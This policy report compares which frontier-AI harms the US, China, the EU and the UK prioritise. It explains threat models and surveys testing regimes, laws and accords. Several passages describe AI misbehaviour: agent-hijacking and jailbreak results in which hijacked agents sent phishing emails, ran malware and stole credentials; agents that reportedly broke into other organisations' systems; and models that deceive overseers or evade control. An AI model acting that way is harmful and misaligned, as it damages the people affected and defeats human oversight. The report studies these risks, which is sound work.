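# Which Frontier AI Harms the US, China, the EU and the UK Put First, and Whether They Could Share One List

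## What is a threat model, and how can one tell which harms a government puts first?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the agents that run on them (programs that plan and carry out tasks with little human help). The term has no fixed technical threshold. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, defines it by capability in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and sets no minimum computing power, so what counts as frontier AI changes as the technology advances.

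Governments began to organise around frontier AI in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit. The United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom all signed the summit's declaration on the risks of frontier models and the need to cooperate on them. Since then, they have worked through different institutions. In the United States, the main body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department that tests models and was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In China, the Cyberspace Administration (CAC) leads, and a national standards committee known as TC260 drafts AI standards under its guidance. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) places the CAC directly under the Communist Party's propaganda department. In the EU, the European Commission's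 AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act of 2024. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government founded during the 2023 summit to evaluate frontier models.

All four say they want to prevent harm from AI. To compare which harms they mean, one needs a few terms from safety engineering.

### From hazard to harm

An AI model might help an attacker break into a hospital's computer network. Engineers call a potential source of harm a hazard, and the hazard here is the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The hospital's security staff could use the same skill to find and patch those flaws. For that reason, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats a dangerous capability as the hazard and the attack as a separate event that may or may not follow.

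The harm pathway is the chain of events from the hazard to the damage. Suppose a developer releases a model and a criminal gang gains access to it. The model finds a hospital's unpatched server and writes the code that gets the gang in. The gang encrypts the patient records and demands a ransom, the wards lose their drug charts, the hospital turns ambulances away, and a patient dies on the longer drive. Someone can intervene at every link. The developer can weaken the model's hacking ability or block the gang's requests, the hospital can patch the server, and good backups can shorten the outage. Two governments can therefore worry about the same harm but write different rules, because they intervene at different links, such as the model or the hospital.

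A threat model is an account of who or what could cause harm, by which pathway, and to whom. In the hospital case, it is a gang with modest skills using a publicly available model against patients. Small changes to this account matter a great deal. If the attacker is a foreign intelligence service with its own expert hackers, the model may add little, and restricting it would do little to protect patients. If an AI agent leaves a security exercise and enters the hospital's network by itself, the damage could be identical, but there is no attacker. Chin points out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models uses the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" already has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin agrees with the choice because he thinks "threat" implies somebody who threatens. The definition above says "who or what", so it covers both the gang and the AI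 agent.

A hazard taxonomy is an ordered list of hazards with rules for deciding where each case belongs. The World Internet Conference sorts the effects of frontier AI into five areas, including "Misuse and Criminal Risks" and "Critical System Risks". A ransomware attack on a hospital network could fit either area, because it is a crime against a critical system. Unless a rule settles which aspect counts, two officials can file the same attack under different areas and report different totals. Comparing four governments' lists also requires a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy onto those of another.

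### Five kinds of harm

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fear is that a model will guide a malicious person through steps that used to require expert training, although researchers still dispute how much language models help on their own.

Cyber offence is the use of AI to attack computer systems or make such attacks easier, as in the hospital case. Such an attack can be entirely digital, so an AI agent could in principle carry it out without a human operator.

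Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Chin distinguishes a sudden version, in which one extremely capable system acts against human interests, from a gradual one, in which AI displaces human labour until people lose their autonomy.

Content security is the Chinese regulatory aim of keeping prohibited political, social and other material out of a service's output. The prohibited text or image is itself the harm, whether or not anyone acts on it.

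In EU law, fundamental rights are the rights that the EU's Charter guarantees, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. An AI system can violate them without an attacker or a malfunction. For example, a hiring tool can work as its makers intended and still mark down applicants from one ethnic group.

These five do not fit one threat model. The danger may come from a person seeking a weapon, the AI itself, text on a screen or an employer's routine use of software, and the victim may be a city, a political order or a single job applicant. A list of hazards reflects a judgement about whose injuries count. Chin's list of six catastrophic risks, drawn from what researchers commonly discuss, covers climate damage and war between states but has no category for content security or fundamental rights.

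### One Chinese word for safety and security

Chinese engineers and officials use one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, separates the two with a rule of thumb from the engineers Bloomfield and Rushby: safety concerns harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns harm the surroundings do to the system. The gang's entry into the hospital network is a security event. If the intruders then alter the dose that a machine delivers, the event is also a safety accident.

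Zhao's clearest example comes from British policy. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to focus its work on national security and criminal misuse. In Chinese the two names would look the same, because *anquan* is the usual translation of both "safety" and "security".

Translating from Chinese into English is more of a problem, because the translator has to choose between "safety" and "security". TC260 used "safety" in the English title of its general risk document of September 2024, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), but "security" in its own English title for the requirements on generative AI services it published that February. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) instead called the requirements TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial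 Intelligence Services* (2024), because they judged that the drafters mainly had accidents and unforeseen problems in mind, not sabotage. A reader would not guess from either English word that the appendix is about what a chatbot's training data and answers may contain.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes mistakes in both directions in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024). China's first rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required companies to complete *anquan* evaluations, which were meant to stop politically sensitive content and content that infringed citizens' economic or social rights. A reader in London might instead picture experts testing a model for dangerous abilities.

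In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to oversee the *anquan* of AI. Sheehan takes the word here to mean protection from large-scale threats to the public rather than censorship, because the clause appears beside food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the party deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. A February 2025 study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, gives this reading some support. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the session put AI risks under "public security" together with disaster prevention. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an official explainer to the 2024 document mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms but left out the extreme risks that Western researchers usually mean by AI safety.

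Zhao proposes that Chinese scientists keep *anquan* for safety and write *anbao* (安保) for security, leaving the titles of existing laws and standards alone. He concedes that settled usage is the strongest objection, but fears that doing nothing will leave a gap in the evidence. In his hypothetical example, the makers of a driverless car claim to have handled every hazard they identified, and an attacker then gets past the check on software updates and changes how the car perceives the road. If the review documents call everything an *anquan* problem, the reviewers may examine the hazard analysis and never ask for a threat model. Comparing national lists raises the same problem, because an entry that reads "*anquan* risk" could match a safety hazard, a security hazard or a content rule abroad, and only the surrounding text can show which. Some analysts write "safety/security" without specifying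 which they mean.

### Four signs of priority

Officials describe many harms as grave, so these descriptions are poor evidence of which harms they put first. What they fund, require and punish is better evidence. Readers can check four signs in public documents.

| Sign | What counts | What it would look like in the hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | A public body describes the harm in an official text | A national strategy warns of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals |
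| Public testing | The state pays people to measure whether models can cause the harm | A government laboratory sets a model to work on a mock hospital network |
| Release condition | A developer may not offer the model or service until it completes a test or filing that covers the harm | The developer must show before launch that the model refuses to write intrusion code |
| Penalty | The law punishes somebody over the harm | A regulator fines a developer that skipped the check |

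A government can name a harm in a paragraph. Testing for it takes money and scarce staff, a condition on release delays products the government may want on the market, and a penalty needs a legal basis. These steps give a rough order of how seriously a government takes a harm, though it can skip some of them, as when a parliament sets fines for a harm that no public laboratory has measured.

A voluntary check does not count as a release condition. Under President Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a bill, introduced in the House of Representatives on 10 November, that would require a review before release. If Congress passes it, American practice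 will move from one row of the table to the next. Ordinary hacking laws already punish the gang in all four jurisdictions, so a penalty distinguishes the four only where a law ties it to AI.

China's requirements prominently mention some harms that the required assessment doesn't test for. TC260's requirements of February 2024 guide the assessment that providers of public chatbots submit when they file with the regulator. In the general provisions, the committee tells providers to be cautious about AI that may deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. Judged by those provisions alone, loss of control and CBRN would be near the top of China's list.

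But the warning is in chapter 4, and the assessment covers chapters 5 to 8. Providers must test their models with questions based on an appendix of 31 risks, from incitement to subvert the state to the leaking of trade secrets. The appendix does not list weapons, malware, deception or self-replication. A catch-all entry for other illegal content might cover a recipe for a weapon, but a provider could meet the requirements without asking about one. China later turned the document into a national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in force since November 2025. It keeps the 31 risks but leaves the warning out of the main text. The 2024 document therefore names weapons as a harm, but they have no clear place among the release conditions. This doesn't prove that Chinese officials are unconcerned about weapons.

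### What the signs miss

The four rows omit classified work. An intelligence agency may spend heavily on a harm that no public laboratory studies, and the House bill would assign its reviews to the National Security Agency, which seldom publishes its findings. Unclassified testing can also go unpublished. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that CAISI has stopped publishing its research and that officials there had been told to report informally to a White House office, an account that rests on two unnamed former officials. The same article put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, but one office's budget is not a reliable measure of how much Washington cares. The rows also omit military uses, which the World Internet Conference deliberately leaves out of its survey.

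Priorities can also differ within a country and change over time. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains that federal and state measures are not always consistent. Policy can also change under one president. In June the president wanted the government to look at models before release, but on 29 September he signed an accord with six companies that relies on what he called "self-policing". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction. In China, Sheehan found several parts of the state competing to lead on AI. A sentence such as "China puts content first" is therefore shorthand for what a particular agency did on a particular date.

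Legal habits also distort the picture, because a government that prefers statutes will have more release conditions and penalties than one that prefers voluntary agreements, whichever harms its officials worry about most. It is therefore safer to first compare the harms each government tests for or punishes with those it only mentions, and then compare across jurisdictions. A condition on paper may also be weaker in practice. The CSET team that translated China's 2025 standard doubted how far regulators could enforce its stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

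## Which AI harms do US federal agencies and states act on?

On paper, the federal government names fewer AI harms than it did in 2023, and in 2026 it has concentrated on one of them, cyber offence. California and New York instead passed laws about rare disasters. Both laws cover AI systems that escape their operators' control, a danger that federal officials have only recently begun to address in practice.

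### The broad list of 2023

President Biden set the first federal list of AI harms in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. It defined the models of concern as those that might help non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. Other parts dealt with discrimination, privacy, workers' rights and AI-generated fakes. The order covered every one of the five kinds of harm described earlier except content security.

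The Commerce Department then created the US AI Safety Institute inside its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute's July 2024 guidelines advised developers on preventing misuse of their models against "individuals, public safety, and national security", according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). A companion NIST document on generative AI listed twelve risks, including weapons information, biased output, environmental damage and invented facts.

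The institute's testing covered a narrower range of harms than Biden's order. In late 2024, it carried out its first joint pre-release evaluation with the British institute, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two teams measured the model's biological and cyber skills, its ability to write software and develop AI, and the strength of its safeguards. They did not test for discrimination or privacy harms, which take up much of Biden's order.

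### What dropped out in 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he set a federal policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI, as quoted in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* describes the new body as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". CAISI would look at "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025) and at foreign influence through rival countries' AI. Lutnick also told it to resist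 burdensome regulation abroad. His list did not include loss of control, discrimination or privacy. The word "demonstrable" favours harms that testers can already measure, and it is much easier to count the servers a model breaks into than to show that it would deceive its overseers.

A month later the White House restored part of the older list in *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan gave CAISI a leading part in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It also proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on how models work inside and how people can control them. This brought loss of control back as a research subject, but the plan did not require developers to take any test for it.

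The plan gave social harms less weight, calling on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risk. In their place, the administration added a concern about political slant. Frontier models that the federal government buys must reflect "objective truth" and avoid "top-down ideological bias", according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan also called for tests of whether Chinese models follow their government's narratives (South China Morning Post, *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*).

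### What CAISI measured in Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation under the plan on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI ran them on 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and other agencies. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

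The security results were more lopsided. In an agent hijacking attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make it abandon its user's task. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI rated DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those built on the American frontier models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

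Hijacking mostly hurts the business that deployed the agent and the people whose data it handles. Jailbreaking can endanger everyone else, but how much depends on what the model can do once it complies, and CAISI had found the DeepSeek models weaker at hacking. A weak model that complies with every request may be less dangerous than a capable one that refuses nine times in ten. NIST's summary has no figure for how much DeepSeek's models would help someone make a weapon, although Lutnick had put biological and chemical threats in CAISI's remit. It also gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, so readers can't tell how often the American agents were hijacked.

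CAISI then tested how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives when asked "politically sensitive questions", according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). The DeepSeek models gave four times as many such answers as the American ones, though the absolute rates were modest. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports rates for V3.1 of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese.

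A later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, covered the same two areas. NIST reported a "CCP alignment score" for Kimi, other Chinese models and GPT-5. In the capability tests, the models' scores again differed widely on cyber tasks. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the seven models scored between 16.7% and 73.5%, while on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, all seven scored between 85.5% and 90.2%.

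The narrative score is a content test, although the US government does not regulate political content. The First Amendment would stop Congress from banning most of the answers that CAISI marked down. In China, a provider must complete a content assessment to file a public chatbot, whereas DeepSeek didn't need a good mark from CAISI to offer its models to Americans. For companies that sell to the federal government, though, the "objective truth" rule comes close to a content requirement for release.

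The US and China can also judge the same answer in opposite ways. A chatbot that repeats Beijing's position on Taiwan may be doing what its Chinese filing requires, but the same reply could raise its score for party narratives at CAISI. To run that test, CAISI had to decide which political claims are misleading. Lutnick's comment on the results, that "American AI dominates", is a reason for caution about the framing, but it doesn't cast doubt on the hijacking and jailbreaking results, which other laboratories can try to repeat.

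CAISI, now CAISSI, has also worked on chemical risk. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds AI tests and training data, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions with ambiguous uses, such as how to synthesise a protein, which expert chemists chose and people with doctorates reviewed. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were typically right about half the time, while the best was right about 67% of the time. Even when models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they usually answered it. Scale's research lead expected models to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

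DualChem is better evidence of priority than a paragraph in a strategy, because writing it required paying chemists. However, it only measures answers to questions, and someone with a correct answer about synthesis would still need to take several more steps to make a weapon.

It is unclear whether the centre can do more of this. América TeVé published the Associated Press account of the centre's finances and reporting lines in Spanish as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. According to that version, the centre hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre's reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped appearing.

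### Hacking comes first in 2026

Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), concerns one hazard, the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. It requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring these capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects military networks, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order's voluntary early access applies to those models. The order has no equivalent test for biological or chemical weapons, or for loss of control.

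It also covers defending against attacks and prosecuting attackers. Trump told the cybersecurity agency CISA to get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate, to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. He ordered a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate their repair. He also told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. In the hospital example, the government would measure the model's hacking skill, help the hospital patch its server and prosecute the gang, but the developer would have no new obligation.

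The White House finished the voluntary testing framework on 3 August, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies (Stanciuc 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). Officials did not release the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day they met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to explain the framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy with the secrecy. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also means that outsiders can't check what the NSA counts as a dangerous level of skill, and foreign governments can't compare it with their own thresholds.

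### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company promises internal controls to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and to ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor assesses them, and a board committee receives the reports.

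The Accord creates no new legal duty, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It also provides for no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass their audits using different definitions of a chemical threat. The signatories did agree to meet and set standards, and they acknowledged in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

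After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies that signed the AI accord would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they should have minimum internal standards for their controls, and each board committee should aim to have reviewed compliance. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which reports these dates, mentions no penalty for missing them.

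Any penalty would probably come from consumer law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord but finds that it leaves the government's role open. He notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that breaks a public promise. The FTC has already opened an investigation of several AI companies over unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), expects it to compel testimony and documents. A case over a broken promise would punish the breach whichever hazard the promise covered, so it would be weak evidence that Washington ranks chemical weapons above fraud.

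Five days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it will consult groups from AI companies to religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders are the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, and officials from the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government. It will also examine how companies report AI-related breaches and hacks, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Baker Botts expects it to consider whether existing liability laws can apply to AI companies. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force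 gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter in mid-October.

Clayton raised a different risk with the Wall Street Journal, saying that "the risk of not being first is high." Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026). The Force's report may provide an official list of harms, but as of December the federal list has to be pieced together from separate documents.

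| Federal text | Weapons | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Other harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, October 2023 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Models that evade human control through deception | Discrimination, privacy, workers' rights, fakes |
| Lutnick's CAISI statement, June 2025 | Biological, chemical | Yes | Not named | Foreign influence |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive | Yes | A subject for research | Chinese state narratives, ideological bias |
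| Trump's order, June 2026 | Not named | Yes, with a classified benchmark | Not named | Theft of American technology |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Biological, chemical | Yes | Models that hack or access systems in unintended ways | Not named |

Cyber offence is the only harm that appears in every row. Lutnick's statement and the Accord both leave out nuclear weapons, but they list hazards as examples, so the omission means less than it might seem. The Energy Department's laboratories also do classified nuclear work that would not appear in any such list.

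### What the states count as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to a disaster in a single incident. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property. It must also come about in one of three ways:

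- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The second pathway covers an attack only if the model acts without human supervision. In the hospital example, a gang directs the model, so the attack would not be a catastrophic risk under California's definition even if it closed a hundred hospitals. It would be one if an agent did the same thing by itself. The federal benchmark, by contrast, measures how well a model can hack, regardless of who directs it.

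The duties fall mainly on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade their oversight. They must also publish a summary of their assessment when they release a new frontier model, but the state sets no safety threshold that the model must meet. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

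The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, originally set a higher threshold than California's law. It covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought the definition close to California's, including its threshold of 50 people. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also uses the concept of catastrophic risk.

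These thresholds leave out most of what people complain about in AI. A hiring tool that marks down one ethnic group could harm thousands of applicants without killing anyone, and it would not count as a catastrophe. Some states cover such harms in separate statutes. Illinois, for instance, has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI in ways that discriminate against job applicants.

The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the laws stand unless a judge or Congress overrides them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) lists the federal proposals in circulation in June 2026, including the Great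 American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

### Is loss of control a federal priority?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of models. The practices apply when agents act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' rules or human oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before work resumes, and notify the government. Together with the Accord's clause on unintended hacking, the practices are good evidence that federal officials now name loss of control as a harm.

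There is less evidence that federal agencies act on loss of control. Trump's June order has no benchmark for it, and neither the October practices nor the Accord can delay a release or lead directly to a fine. A developer in California that hides a death caused by a model out of its control breaks state law, but it can ignore the federal practices without legal penalty. The Hindustan Times reported that Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised loss of control when he called for pacing the development of new models.

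For now, the states impose the legal duties on loss of control, and companies do most of the monitoring. The federal government contributes guidance, some research, and a secret test of hacking skill that may also show what an agent could do on its own. That test is relevant because federal texts mostly describe loss of control as a kind of hacking, in which an agent enters a computer system it was supposed to leave alone. California's third pathway is broader because it also covers a model that evades its developer without breaking into anything. Neither the state definitions nor the Accord covers the gradual loss of control that Chin describes, in which people lose their autonomy as AI takes over their work.

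## Which AI harms does the UK government test for?

Britain's main instrument is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for weapons knowledge, hacking skill, willingness to help criminals, loss of control, weak safeguards and influence over people. Its *Our Research Agenda* describes the institute as the world's largest government team dedicated to AI safety and security research. Developers take part voluntarily, and no British statute makes a good result a condition of release. Britain also has no counterpart to California's SB 53.

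### The Bletchley list

Before the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government chose to concentrate on two kinds of frontier risk: misuse, such as using AI to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. A discussion paper for delegates added social harms, although the government noted that the paper did not represent official policy.

Delegates at the UK AI summit discussed four categories of risk. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists them as misuse, mainly by people outside governments; unexpected capabilities; "rogue AI"; and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. The last category, which ranked below the others, included discrimination, lost jobs, concentrated economic power and disinformation. In the chair's statement, the UK government recorded that participants found misuse, loss of control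 and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", and mentioned the wider social effects separately.

Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, objected to this ranking in a speech on the first day. She suggested that when a faulty algorithm throws an elderly man off his healthcare plan, the harm is existential for him. Many campaigners agreed with her. Most of the civil society groups in London that week had not been invited to Bletchley, so they met at the British Library.

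Inviting China may also have influenced which threats the talks covered, since an argument between rivals would have spoiled the event. According to CSIS, the cybersecurity talks seemed to cover only attackers who don't work for a state, such as criminal gangs, while officials in Washington worried a great deal about China.

On loss of control, the delegates regarded the models of the time as "relatively easily controlled", but they were warier of models that anyone can download. According to the chairs' summaries, which the UK government published, nobody can withdraw such a model once it turns out to have dangerous capabilities.

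### What changed with the name in 2025

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that "security" better described the institute's focus on serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

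Officials played down the change. Kyle said the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. People outside government took the change more seriously. The Press Association's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* (McKeon, 2025) treated it as a real cut, and Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said he was "deeply concerned".

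The earlier record mostly supports Hogarth. The government's two categories for Bletchley were misuse and loss of control, and the institute's 2024 joint evaluation with the US had no test for discrimination. But one evaluation doesn't show everything the institute tested for, and the announcement ruled out work that it might have expanded.

Loss of control stayed in the UK institute's remit. A written statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), warned that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. It also committed the institute to testing open and closed models wherever they come from. Lutnick's list for the renamed American institute omitted loss of control.

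### What AISI measures

AISI chooses its subjects by asking whether a harm could be severe and widespread or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government research body is the right place to work on it. Its 2025 agenda names six risk domains: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. Discrimination isn't one of them. A separate team studies safeguards. AISI withholds some of its methods because the work is sensitive.

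As a trusted partner, the institute can also test a version of a model that the public never sees, with the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour switched off, to find out what the underlying model can do. A high score in such a test means the model has a dangerous capability, but whether a criminal could use it also depends on the filters.

**Chemical and biological misuse.** AISI calls this area "dual-use science" because the knowledge that helps a medical researcher can also help someone make a weapon. The agenda gives no details of this work, so the best public evidence comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It pools results from more than 30 models tested since November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

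Researchers use plasmids, small loops of DNA, to carry genes into cells. Designing one used to take weeks, and AISI's researchers think AI might now cut this to days. They concluded that some of the barriers that limit risky research to trained specialists "are eroding", as Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports. Plasmid design is routine in ordinary laboratories, so this finding, like the DualChem results, concerns only one step towards a weapon.

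The AI Security Institute is also recruiting someone to work on specialised biological models rather than chatbots. According to the job advert, this person would check whether good results on a computer carry over to real experiments, and would study safeguards such as access controls. The check matters because a model can do well on a written or simulated task and still be of little use in the lab.

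AISI describes **cyber misuse** in more detail than any other domain. By the time of the agenda, it had more than 80 automated tests, which covered finding software flaws, gathering intelligence on a target, and building tools and malware. The hardest tests required roughly the skill of a cybersecurity expert.

Automated tests are quick, but they tend to underestimate what a skilled attacker could get out of a model. AISI therefore also has teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model to find the least human help it needs to finish a task and the most it can do in open-ended use. The agenda also includes plans for studies that would directly test whether a model makes novices a threat, by comparing less skilled people who have an AI model with similar people who have only the internet.

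In 2026 much of the attention has gone to cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. A model has to work through a chain of steps without human help, and one of the simulated attacks has 32 steps. The AI Security Institute says the chain starts when the attacker first gains access to the network, so in the hospital example, a range would measure what the model could do once the gang was inside. On 13 April the institute reported continued improvement in its cyber tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

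AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves. That length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over two years, doubling every eight months multiplies the length by eight, while doubling every five months multiplies it by about 28. The strongest models released since February have improved faster still.

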